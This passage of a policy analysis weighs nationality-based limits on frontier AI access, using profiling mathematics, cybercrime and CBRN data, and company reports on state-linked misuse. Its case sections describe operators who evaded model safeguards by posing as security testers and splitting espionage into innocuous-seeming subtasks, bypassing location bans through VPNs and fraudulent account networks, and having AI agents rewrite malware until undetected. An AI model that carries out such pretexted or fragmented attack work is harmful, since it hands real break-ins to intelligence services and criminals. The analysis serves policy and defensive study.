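A defender of the June order could accept all of this arithmetic and reply that a developer that refuses every foreigner does not need to know which of them are dangerous. If all 1,000 dangerous users are foreign, a ban on all foreigners covers every one of them, even though nationality is a nearly worthless signal, while the narrower rule against countries of concern misses 500. But the full ban also shuts out all 90 million foreign users, including people who use the model to defend computer systems.

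Whether the limit is worth having depends on how much damage each attacker would do. Suppose losing access costs a harmless user $100 on average, and the limit keeps out everyone it applies to. Blocking all foreign users then costs about $9 billion, or $9 million for each dangerous user. The limit is worth having if a typical dangerous user would do more than $9 million in damage. That threshold is not especially high for a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

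But if the possible damage is that large, the same reasoning soon applies to Americans. In the version of the example where 95% of dangerous users are foreign, blocking foreigners is worthwhile once the average attacker would do about $9.5 million of damage, and blocking Americans too becomes worthwhile at $20 million. Blocking only foreigners is the best option only if the damage lies between those two figures. Below that range the developer should leave the model open, and above it withdraw the model from everyone.

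The range is wider if dangerous Americans are rarer, and it disappears if Americans account for 10% of the attackers, since both groups are then equally risky. It also widens if a government gives more weight to its own citizens' losses than to foreigners' losses, as many governments probably do. This weighting gives a government a reason to prefer a nationality limit, but it has nothing to do with which users are dangerous.

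### Checking people in proportion to their risk

A developer could also admit foreigners but check them more often. Researchers have studied such selective checking mainly at airports. In Badger's *Hey TSA, Racial Profiling Doesn't Work*, the computer scientist William Press says he was "flabbergasted" by a flaw he found in it.

*Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) models a search for one wrongdoer hidden among many people. The authorities know exactly how likely each person is to be the wrongdoer, and a check always reveals the truth. But the checkpoints keep no record of earlier checks, so officers can pick the same innocent traveller repeatedly. Press defines strong profiling as checking people at least in proportion to their risk. *Traditional Profiling Ineffective, Study Says* (ASIS International, 2009) gives the example of officers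 checking citizens of one country ten times as often as everyone else because they are ten times as risky.

Let p be the probability that a given person is the wrongdoer, and q the chance that any given check falls on that person. The average number of checks before officers find the wrongdoer is the sum of p/q over the whole population. With N people, random checks make q equal to 1/N for everyone, so the sum is N. Checks in proportion to risk make q equal to p, so each person contributes 1 and the sum is again N. Concentrating on high-risk people in this way is no faster on average because officers repeatedly check the innocent people among them.

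Press showed that the best choice is to make q proportional to the square root of p. According to Scientific American's *Face Value*, this means a person who is nine times as risky as another should face three times as many checks. The following results are for an invented population of 1,000 people, 100 of whom are each nine times as risky as each of the other 900.

| Method | Average number of checks to find the wrongdoer |
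|---|---|
| Random, with repeats | 1,000 |
| In proportion to risk, with repeats | 1,000 |
| By the square root of risk, with repeats | 800 |
| Each person once, in random order | about 500 |
| Each person once, riskiest first | about 300 |

An AI developer's position is closer to the last two rows because it keeps records. It can check the identity behind each account once and record the result, so Press's objection mostly does not apply to checks at sign-up, where starting with the riskiest accounts would help. The objection applies more strongly to staff who review conversations. A harmless account may later become harmful, so reviewers have to return to the same accounts, and those who concentrate too heavily on one nationality will waste time rechecking the same innocent people.

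An outright ban doesn't fit either version of the model, because Press assumes that each check reveals whether the person is the wrongdoer, and a developer that turns away every foreigner learns nothing about them. His result also doesn't support judging people by behaviour instead of nationality, since the mathematics is the same wherever the risk estimates come from.

The estimates have to be right. If the 100 people in the example were no riskier than the rest, checking them in proportion to their supposed risk would take 1,640 checks on average, compared with 1,000 for random checks. Press also warned about wrong estimates, according to Badger. A government with little evidence about who misuses frontier models should therefore be wary of concentrating its checks on one group.

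### How people respond to a profile

Press's wrongdoer does nothing to avoid detection. In *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11* (2006), Bernard Harcourt, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, asks what happens when attackers adapt. He accepts, as a matter of simple probability, that profiling a group with a higher rate of offending will catch more offenders at first. Afterwards, members of the profiled group are more likely to be caught and may offend less, while everyone else is less likely to be caught and may offend more.

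Whether profiling reduces offences overall depends on which group responds to it more strongly. If the profiled group responds less than the others, profiling can increase the total number of offences. In one of Harcourt's hypothetical cases, the average rate across society rises from 1.15 to 1.3 offences per 100 million people. He sees no reason to assume that both groups respond equally, because whatever leads one group to offend more, such as religious conviction, may also make its members harder to deter.

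Terrorist organisations can also recruit people who do not fit the profile. Harcourt cites Israel, where the first suicide bombers were religious young men, but women and secular Palestinians joined them from 2002. He found no empirical study of racial profiling against terrorism and concludes that nobody knows whether it reduces attacks or increases them. He also concedes that such organisations may recruit outside the profile whether or not the police use one.

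Only part of this carries over to AI accounts. A foreigner's loss of access to a model gives an American fraudster no new reason to commit fraud. The fraudster would gain only if the developer began to watch Americans less closely. The point about recruitment carries over better and may even be stronger online. A bombing requires someone willing to risk death or prison, while a foreign group trying to get around a nationality limit may need only an eligible person who will open an account and hand over the password, perhaps without knowing why. A person acting alone, with no such contact, has a harder time getting around the limit.

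### Learning who gets through

Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, describe how a group can find out which of its members a profile misses. They studied a computer system that the United States introduced in 1999 to select air passengers for extra screening. The profile was secret, but passengers could tell whether the system had selected them. A terrorist cell could therefore send unarmed members on ordinary flights, see who was not selected, and assign the real mission to one of them.

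In their example, airport staff can search 8% of passengers thoroughly. They assume that a thorough search catches an armed attacker 75% of the time and ordinary screening 25% of the time. If staff choose all 8% at random, they catch

0.08 × 75% + 0.92 × 25% = 29% of attackers

If they instead choose 6% by profile and 2% at random, an attacker who knows that the profile will not select them faces only the random searches. Staff then catch

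0.02 × 75% + 0.98 × 25% = 26% of attackers

Profiling does better than random selection only if the profile flags the person who carries out the attack more than 6% of the time. In simulations of 7,000 attacks for each set of assumptions, profiling became worse than random selection once a cell required four flights without a flag before it attacked. A more accurate profile made little difference.

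Martonosi and Barnett (2006) reply in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?* that a test flight can also discourage an attacker. They imagine a lone terrorist who will attack only with at least a 25% chance of success. The profile has a 60% chance of flagging him. An attack would succeed 15% of the time if he is flagged and 80% of the time if he is not. If he attacks without testing the system, his overall chance of success is 41%. If he takes a test flight first, he attacks only if the system does not flag him, so the chance of a successful attack falls to 32%.

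That result depends on the terrorist being alone. If a group has two members and the system judges them independently, it has a 64% chance of missing at least one of them. The group's chance of success after testing is then 64% × 80%, or 51%, which is higher than if a single member had attacked without testing first. But Martonosi and Barnett question the assumption of independence, because intelligence services may recognise links between members and flag them together.

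A nationality limit is in some ways easier for an attacker to test than the airport system. The rule is public, applicants learn at sign-up whether they have passed, and a failed attempt takes minutes and need not reveal any plan. Citizenship rarely changes, so a person who gets through once will probably get through again. The assumption that the group has varied members is reasonable for an intelligence service or a large criminal gang, but not for a lone attacker.

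Airport profiling uses up searches that staff could otherwise make at random, which is how it can do worse than no profiling at all. A nationality limit is different because a developer can add one without weakening its other safeguards. The limit may achieve nothing against a group with an eligible member, but it need not increase the risk. It would increase the risk if the developer moved staff from monitoring conversations to checking passports, or relaxed its safeguards for Americans because it thought the limit had excluded the dangerous users.

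Martonosi and Barnett also compared improving the profile with improving the screening that everyone undergoes. In their main example, ordinary screening stops 20% of attackers, thorough screening stops 50%, and the profile flags half of all attackers. Raising both screening rates by five percentage points, as a better metal detector for all passengers might do, stops another 5% of attackers. Making the profile five points more likely to flag an attacker stops only another 1.5%, because even flagged attackers often get through. For a frontier model, the safeguards that apply to every account are the equivalent of ordinary screening. Improving them would also help stop attackers who had already passed the nationality check.

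## Foreign state services as the threat

The case for a nationality limit is strongest when the expected attacker is a hostile intelligence or military service. Most officers of such a service are citizens of the state they work for, so a user's nationality is evidence about whether they work for it. The service also has chosen targets and people ready to use a model's output, so a small gain in speed may do more harm there than a large gain would in the hands of a novice. Lutnick appealed to this fear when he cited military intelligence users in his June letter.

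This threat model is easy to specify. The actor is a service such as the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence agency, or a contractor working for one. It wants military secrets, better weapons or influence over another country's politics. It can already hack and write propaganda, and it wants a model so that fewer people can do more. Its staff get access by giving false details or using somebody else's account. The harm comes when they break into a ministry, finish a weapon sooner or spread a forged document. Most of the public evidence that this happens comes from AI companies' reports on their own users.

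### The Claude Code campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that ran largely on Claude Code, its programming tool. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

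A human operator chose the target of each attack. The group's software then divided the work among several copies of Claude, giving each a small task that looked legitimate on its own, such as scanning a network or testing a password. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing a client's defences. Claude mapped the target's systems, searched for flaws and wrote code to exploit them. The operators stepped in mainly to approve the break-in, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to take.

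Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent 1–4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent 2–10 minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude spent 2–6 hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent 5–20 minutes. At its busiest, the system made several requests per second, which no team could do by hand.

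The model mainly added labour rather than new techniques. The group relied mostly on open-source security tools that anyone can download. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Even so, a service that can run several break-ins with a few minutes of staff time each can attack targets it would once have ignored.

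Anthropic published no evidence for its attribution to China. The targets and the group's professional level of organisation would fit a state service, but outsiders cannot check how the company ruled out a criminal group or another state. If the attribution is right, the group had probably got around Anthropic's refusal to serve users in China.

### State-linked users in 2026

Anthropic described a much wider range of state-linked users in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The table shows some of them.

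| Suspected user | Task | Main grounds for attribution | What Claude added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Spying on more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe | A Russian-speaking operator, methods, targets and earlier public reporting | Automated much of the operation, including rewriting malware |
| Chinese defence researcher | Planning how to jam radars and suppress air defences | Account data and content that pointed to military research institutions | Helped build about 16 software modules |
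| Chinese local police and state security offices | Monitoring dissidents at home and abroad | Official report templates and use of a government database | Produced daily briefings |
| Three Iranian propaganda institutions | Planning influence campaigns | Users named their employers, and public sources confirmed their roles | Did planning work that would otherwise need a staffed office |
| Officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Campaigning against the Muslim Brotherhood and UN investigators | Instructions that named senior officials as recipients | Wrote briefings, testimony and files on critics |
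| Consultant for Mali's intelligence service | Building a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards | Not published | Did most of the software engineering |

The Russian case best supports the fear of a skilled service. Anthropic considers its findings consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the US and British governments link to the SVR. The attackers stole email from drone component manufacturers and spent several days reverse-engineering a drone's vision system. They also had AI agents watch for security products that detected their malware and rewrite it until it went undetected. Automation like this shortens the time defenders gain when they learn to recognise a tool and attackers have to replace it.

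Some outside evidence supports this account. The group had broken into hotel WiFi suppliers and sent guests to pages that tried to install malware. According to Anthropic, Microsoft described the same method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. Google has also found Iranian and Chinese hackers using language models to build attack infrastructure, invent personas and get past companies' defences, as Raphael Kahan (2026) reported in Hebrew for the Israeli news site ynet.

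In the weapons cases, Claude mostly saved programming time for people who already had the expertise and equipment. The Chinese defence researcher developed 12 versions of the radar-jamming software, and partway through changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Another user in China drafted a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes. But a weapons project in a hostile country may not belong to the state. Anthropic concluded that the developers of a Russian drone swarm were a small freelance team, although they claimed state funding.

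None of these users had the models that the June order restricted. Anthropic found misuse only of its weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, apart from one case of distillation. Fable 5 had been on sale for just three days when the order arrived, so these findings are weak evidence of what foreign services would have done with it. An official could reasonably have expected them to want the stronger model too.

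Stronger models can also have stronger safeguards. Anthropic describes a researcher in an unsupported region who planned experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. The company's biological safeguards blocked such work on its better models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest. Anthropic estimates that these two gave limited, mostly clerical help. The location rule had failed to keep the researcher out, but the safeguards that apply to every user prevented the researcher from using the better models for this work.

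### The Russian and Iranian influence campaigns

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind two covert influence campaigns, one from Russia and one from Iran. Both campaigns, described in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, hid behind people or organisations that seemed independent.

The Russian operators ran a fake research organisation called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America, and recruited people in the region to do its research. OpenAI believes these employees "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation", according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Much of what the centre published seems to have been the employees' own research rather than AI-generated text.

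The operators controlled the centre through an invented person named Mia Clark. They used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They also used it to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Most of the campaign was meant to damage Ukraine's reputation, but some of it seemed designed to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Some of the false claims spread far enough to draw official denials. OpenAI placed the operation in Category 5 of the six-level Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its original audience. OpenAI had never before disrupted an operation at that level.

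OpenAI did not firmly attribute the campaign, but it saw links to Politology, a successor to the influence operations of the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner Group. Anthropic separately linked Politology to a Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who produced pro-Russian material for a local radio station. According to Anthropic, outside researchers assess that the SVR took control of Politology in late 2023. The two companies found links to Politology using different data, although both may have drawn on the same public investigations of Wagner.

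The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered articles about the US–Iran conflict to online publications. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished under those names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles, write to editors and generate social media comments, which attracted little attention. OpenAI did not identify who was responsible. The accounts seemed to come from Iran and the operators wrote mainly in Persian, but that alone does not show that they worked for a state service.

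AI was not essential to either campaign. Without ChatGPT, the Russian operators would still have had their research centre, employees and forgeries. OpenAI commented that both campaigns closely resembled complex influence operations from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier. Anthropic found that most of the influence campaigns on its platform attracted little or no real engagement, and that the widest reach came through state media. DiResta (2026) also notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that it is unclear how much such campaigns change what people think. Influence work is therefore a weaker reason for a nationality limit than hacking.

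### What the companies cannot see

These reports do not show what share of dangerous users work for foreign states, and coverage depends on that share. Each developer mainly sees activity on its own platform, while attackers often use several. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes attackers who may switch between AI models at different stages of their work. The Chinese defence researcher connected the radar-jamming software to a second model on a private network, which Anthropic could not shut down. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is somewhat broader, covering misuse of other companies' tools as well as Google's own Gemini models.

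Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable or new, and it warns that they are not typical of misuse. Counting the Chinese, Russian and Iranian cases would therefore not show how common such users are.

Investigators find more cases where they look harder. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, and its investigation in Bangui began with a tip from a group that tracks Wagner. Suppose ten users from Chinese agencies and ten from a friendly country's agencies misuse a model. If investigators examine eight of the Chinese users and one of the others, their report would make Chinese agencies look eight times as dangerous, even though the two groups are equally dangerous.

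Limits by location make this worse, because a user in an unsupported country breaks the rules just by connecting. Anthropic banned two researchers who worked on toxins and venoms for using Claude from unsupported countries, although both described their aims as largely therapeutic. The company would have had one less reason to investigate a scientist doing the same work in a supported country.

But the companies may miss the most capable services, since many of the users they caught were careless. The Iranian propagandists hid their location with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from elsewhere, but repeatedly named their employers in conversation. A Chinese user mentioned being an information security officer for the state. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another covert campaign whose operators had ChatGPT polish work reports that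 revealed how they tried to stay hidden. A disciplined service would leave fewer clues, so there are probably more state-linked users than the published cases suggest.

Anthropic's confidence in its attributions also varies. It has high confidence that UAE officials were behind one campaign, but low confidence that a user who tried to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security. The company infers who an operator works for from language, targets, documents and technical traces, and none of its published attributions relies on a passport. Language is a weak guide to citizenship, since a Russian speaker may be Ukrainian, Kazakh or Israeli.

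### Three rules for the same threat

A government that fears a few hostile state services could exclude all foreigners, only nationals of countries of concern, or organisations those countries control. These rules differ on whether to exclude even people close to the threat.

| User | All foreigners | Nationals of countries of concern | Organisations controlled from those countries |
|---|---|---|---|
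| Chinese citizen at a military institute in Beijing | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| American at a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Argentine working for a hidden Russian front | Covered | Not covered | Covered, if the developer discovers the link |
| UAE official | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Uyghur journalist in exile with a Chinese passport | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

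The main weakness of a rule against nationals of countries of concern is that it would treat many critics of those governments like the officers who spy on them. Chinese security offices used Claude to monitor Uyghur organisations, Hong Kong democracy activists and other critics abroad, and Iranian units did the same to opponents of their government. Many of these critics are still citizens of the countries they fled, so the rule would apply to them too.

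A rule based on organisations fits the threat better, since an intelligence officer is dangerous because of their employer. Anthropic's September 2025 ownership rule takes this approach, which especially suits its concern about distillation. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude between May and July 2026 to help train Alibaba's models. It also accuses the Chinese developer Moonshot of secretly forwarding customers' requests to Claude, including those of a user who probably had links to the Chinese military. A commercial company can therefore give a military user access without either opening an account under its real name. Both developers compete with Anthropic, so it also has a commercial reason to publicise these cases.

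In those cases, the ownership rule did not keep out Alibaba or Moonshot, which both used networks of fraudulent accounts. A Chinese company could also avoid the rule by owning 49% of a firm, just under the threshold, while still directing it. A front such as the Social Research Center could avoid it too, because it would not list a Russian owner.

The US chip-access rule of November 2026 uses a broader test. It requires data centres and chip exporters to check their customers for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in countries of concern, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The firm with a 49% owner could count as controlled under this test. Overseas data centres that serve companies in countries such as China, Russia and Iran must also identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration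 moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

Ownership checks are easier to apply to chips than to accounts. Training an advanced model takes a lot of computing power, and relatively few data centre customers buy that much. A spy who wants help with malware needs only an ordinary subscription. Ownership checks therefore suit business customers and distillation better than a lone intelligence officer posing as a private individual.

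Even a rule aimed at state institutions would block a lot of harmless work. Anthropic's 30-day search of adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts in biology, most of them ordinary civilian science. Some had potential military uses, which may justify a restriction. But if most users at a hostile state's institutions are harmless, the share of harmless users must be far higher among that country's citizens in general.

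### Why bar citizens of allied countries?

The published cases point mostly to a few hostile states, so a rule that also excludes Canadians and Japanese needs another justification. The usual one is that hostile services work through third countries. The Commerce Department gave this reason for the chip-access rule, which it meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around export controls by renting chips in foreign data centres. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China.

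AI accounts offer similar routes. Most of the 5,380 fraudulent accounts in the network that Moonshot used seemed to be in Singapore and Japan. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes Russian accounts that promoted an institute which claimed to be in Israel. If a developer refuses only Chinese and Russian citizens, Chinese and Russian intelligence services can pose as people from almost any other country. If it refuses all foreigners, they have to pose as Americans, and the developer needs to recognise only American identity documents instead of those of nearly 200 countries.

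The broader rule, which excludes all foreigners, would also cover state services that no list of hostile countries includes. For example, Anthropic linked officials of the UAE, a US partner, to a network of about 300 fake social media accounts and to false testimony meant for the UN Human Rights Council. A government that worries about any foreign state, not just its rivals, has a better reason to exclude all foreigners.

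As with the June order, however, hostile services can also work through the United States. In three of Anthropic's five biology cases, users in unsupported regions reached Claude through American servers. Supporters of the broader rule sometimes have people like the Latin American researchers in mind, but the Russian operators connected to ChatGPT from Russia through VPNs, so blocking the researchers' accounts would not have stopped the operators.

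The benefit of extending a limit from countries of concern to all foreigners depends on how many operations could use a Canadian or a Brazilian but could not find an American. Suppose 30 hostile operations work through citizens of third countries, and 20 of them could switch to an American account. The extension would then stop ten. In the earlier example of a model with 100 million users, it blocked another 88 million people. At a cost of $100 each, it would cost $8.8 billion, or $880 million for each operation stopped. An attack that shut down a country's power grid might do that much damage, but most of the spying and propaganda in the companies' reports probably did not.

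The Commerce Department took a narrower approach when it faced the same problem with chips. Besides the checks on ownership, it required case-by-case licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considered unusually likely to be used for diversion. Officials could not rely on such a list for long with AI models, because a login, unlike a shipment of chips, can move between countries in seconds. They could still ask developers to look for hidden owners and shared infrastructure wherever an account seems to be. The June order instead covered the Ukrainian and European organisations that the Russian hackers were attacking.

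## Criminals, terrorists and lone attackers as the threat

Ransomware gangs, terrorist groups and lone attackers need not belong to any particular state, so there is no general reason to expect most of them to be foreign. Whether a nationality limit covers them depends on who they are and where they live.

An attacker can be foreign to the company that provides the model or foreign to the victim, and people often merge the two. Whether the limit applies depends on whether the attacker is foreign to the company, but most people who hear of a foreign threat imagine someone foreign to the victim. Four examples show the difference for a US limit on all foreign users.

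| Attacker and victim | Foreign to a US provider? | Foreign to the victim? |
|---|---|---|
| Russian gang extorts a US hospital | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese cult attacks commuters in Tokyo | Yes | No |
| American hacker robs a British retailer | No | Yes |
| American bombs a clinic in California | No | No |

The limit applies to the Russian gang and the Japanese cult, even though the cult attacks other Japanese people. It does not apply to either American. If Japan had an equally good model and the same kind of rule, the cult could use the Japanese model instead.

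### Where cybercriminals operate

Cybercriminals hide their locations and may attack from computers in other countries. Court records identify real people, but only those the police caught. *Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index* (Bruce, Lusthaus and colleagues, 2024) therefore draws on a survey of people who track offenders for a living.

Between March and October 2021, 92 experts, each with at least five years of such work behind them, answered questions about five types of profit-driven crime: technical products such as malware, attacks and extortion, data theft, scams, and money laundering. For each type they named up to five countries as the most significant sources. They then rated each country from 1 to 10 for the impact of its crime and for its offenders' professionalism and technical skill. Bruce and colleagues calculated a score out of 100 for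 each type:

score = average rating × share of experts who named the country × 10

If half the experts named a country and gave it an average rating of 8, it would score 8 × 0.5 × 10 = 40. The overall index combines all five types in a similar way.

| Country | Overall | Attacks and extortion | Scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 58.4 | 81.3 | 21.7 |
| Ukraine | 36.4 | 50.8 | 11.2 |
| China | 27.9 | 24.2 | 15.8 |
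| United States | 25.0 | 17.7 | 22.7 |
| Nigeria | 21.3 | 8.4 | 52.2 |
| Romania | 14.8 | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| North Korea | 10.6 | 25.3 | 2.2 |
| United Kingdom | 9.0 | 4.8 | 7.9 |

The United States comes fourth overall, and only Nigeria scores higher for scams. These scores are not counts of criminals, but they allow a crude estimate. The United States has about 11% of the points received by the top 15 countries, ranging from 7% for attacks and extortion to 14% for money laundering. If criminals were distributed the same way, a US limit would apply to roughly nine out of ten of them. But about 90% of a popular American service's harmless users may also be foreign. In that case, by the earlier Bayes calculation, a foreign user is no more likely than an American to be a criminal.

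A limit on countries of concern looks better. Russia, China, North Korea and Iran together have about 43% of the points. If their citizens made up 2% of users, as in the earlier example, the likelihood ratio would be more than 20. This rule would miss Ukraine, Nigeria and Romania, which are among the top six. Extending it to all foreigners would cover those three, but it would also restrict every foreign bank and hospital that criminals attack.

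The index has several weaknesses as a guide to nationality. Bruce and colleagues asked about where offenders are mainly based, not their nationality, so a Nigerian fraudster in Houston counts towards the United States. They conducted the survey in English and recruited most participants through personal contacts. Of the 92 participants, 39 came from Europe and 27 from North America, but only three from South America. Some evidence suggested that experts rated their own countries higher, though the pattern was inconsistent. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and it left out state hackers and people with mainly personal motives, such as harassers. Corrupt officials may protect some of the criminals it did include, so these criminals are not clearly separate from state services.

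### English-speaking hacking groups

Prosecutions show that the American share includes some very damaging people. In November 2024 the US Justice Department announced charges against five men it linked to Scattered Spider, a loose group of mostly young English speakers who trick companies' staff into giving them access. Four lived in the United States and the fifth came from Scotland. In 2025 a US court sentenced one of them, Noah Urban of Florida, to ten years in prison. In September 2025 British prosecutors charged two teenagers over an attack on London's transport authority.

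Fluent English helps a caller impersonate an employee to an American or British help desk, so it is unsurprising that such a group has members in both countries. A US nationality limit would apply to the British members but leave their American partners with access. But arrests probably exaggerate the role of Americans and Britons, because Western police can arrest a suspect in Florida far more easily than one in Russia.

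Anthropic suspects several Claude users of being affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One of them spoke French, collected passwords and keys by searching 1.8 million Android apps, and sold stolen payment cards from a site whose address imitated that of the French police. The collective's victims included a French retail chain. This user was probably not American and may well have shared a nationality with some of the victims, although language alone cannot establish that. Another suspected affiliate, using AI agents for nearly all the work, broke into a software company and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers.

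Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an analysis by its staff, is consistent with that conclusion. It scored 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, rating the risk that AI added from 0 to 100. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). The tasks users requested were more informative. The 54 users who sought help moving from one computer to another inside a victim's network averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 across all accounts.

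Guru and colleagues do not break these accounts down by nationality. But if skill matters less than it used to, the 2021 map of cybercrime may become less useful. Russia and Ukraine rank high on it partly because they have many expert criminals. If a model can supply the expertise, more of the danger will come from people who have a motive but lack the skill, and they live everywhere, including the United States.

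### Chemical and biological plots

For mass-casualty attacks, the best public data come from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes its database of 593 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots and attacks by non-state actors between 1990 and 2024, nearly all of them ideological. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. The United States had the most, with 49, followed by Iraq with 42 and Japan with 27.

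At least 43% of the attacks took place during an insurgency, in countries such as Iraq, Afghanistan and Syria. Insurgents usually fight in their own country, so many of these attackers would be foreign to an American AI company but not to their victims.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, accounts for the surge of attacks in the early 1990s. It pursued chemical and biological weapons, and in March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Aum had money and trained scientists. It also had a large following in Russia, but the men who carried out the attack were Japanese. A Japanese limit on foreign users would not have applied to them. A US limit would have, but it would not apply to an American cult with the same plans.

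START also keeps a database of 541 individuals who used or sought such weapons between 1932 and 2024. It records where they operated but not their nationality. The United States accounts for 187 of them (34.6%), compared with 42 for the United Kingdom and 28 for Japan. If everyone who operated in the United States was American, a US limit would cover about 65% of the individuals.

Binder thinks the high American figure mostly reflects the openness of US courts, since many other countries never publicly name such suspects. The size of this bias makes a large difference to coverage. Suppose a case in the United States is k times as likely to enter the database as a case elsewhere. The corrected American share is then

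(187/k) / (187/k + 354)

where 354 is the number of other people in the database. If k is 2, the American share falls to 21% and the limit's coverage rises to 79%. If k is 5, the American share is about 10% and coverage about 90%. Nobody knows the true value of k.

The twelve deadliest individuals in the database each carried out a plot that killed five or more people, 203 in total, and all had criminal rather than ideological motives. Binder could confirm an advanced education for only one of them. In a smaller database of purely criminal cases, many attackers poisoned members of the public to hurt an employer or a business rival. People with such grudges usually live near their targets, so a limit based on nationality is poorly suited to finding them.

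### Attackers who consulted chatbots

The best-known attackers who used a chatbot were Americans in the United States, so a nationality limit would not have applied to them. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. In May 2025 Guy Bartkus, a 25-year-old Californian, bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. Federal investigators said he had also asked an AI chat program about explosives.

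The attacks and alleged plots in the 2026 cases were also local. CNN's *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, a Massachusetts teenager charged with the murders had used ChatGPT to look for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about killing his family. *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, reports that Montreal police arrested a teenager in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack for extremist reasons, and allege that the suspect may have used AI in the planning. AP's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) also links AI chats to a mass shooting in Canada. A US nationality limit would have applied to the suspects in Canada if they were not American citizens, but their victims or intended victims were also in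 Canada.

A record of an attacker's conversation with a chatbot doesn't prove that the attack depended on it. People have built bombs from books and websites for decades, and a murderer who writes stories about the crime may gain nothing practical from them. Still, chatbots can give ordinary users real help. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that four popular chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, helped US federal investigators posing as members of the public to plan an attack on the electricity network and a bombing meant to kill many people.

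These cases are also a skewed sample, since journalists who write in English mostly cover North American crimes. By contrast, The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports six cases of people using Claude to develop conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. But companies find more cases among the foreign groups they already suspect, so neither news coverage nor company investigations give a fair sample of dangerous users.

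### Who gains most from help with biology

Biological weapons are the main reason to worry about small groups and lone attackers, because a pathogen that spreads could do damage far out of proportion to the attacker's resources. A model increases this risk if it can give such attackers laboratory skills they lack.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public test of this. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. The tasks used a harmless virus to model the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence.

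The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Only 4 of the 77 participants with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%) and got further through most of the intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

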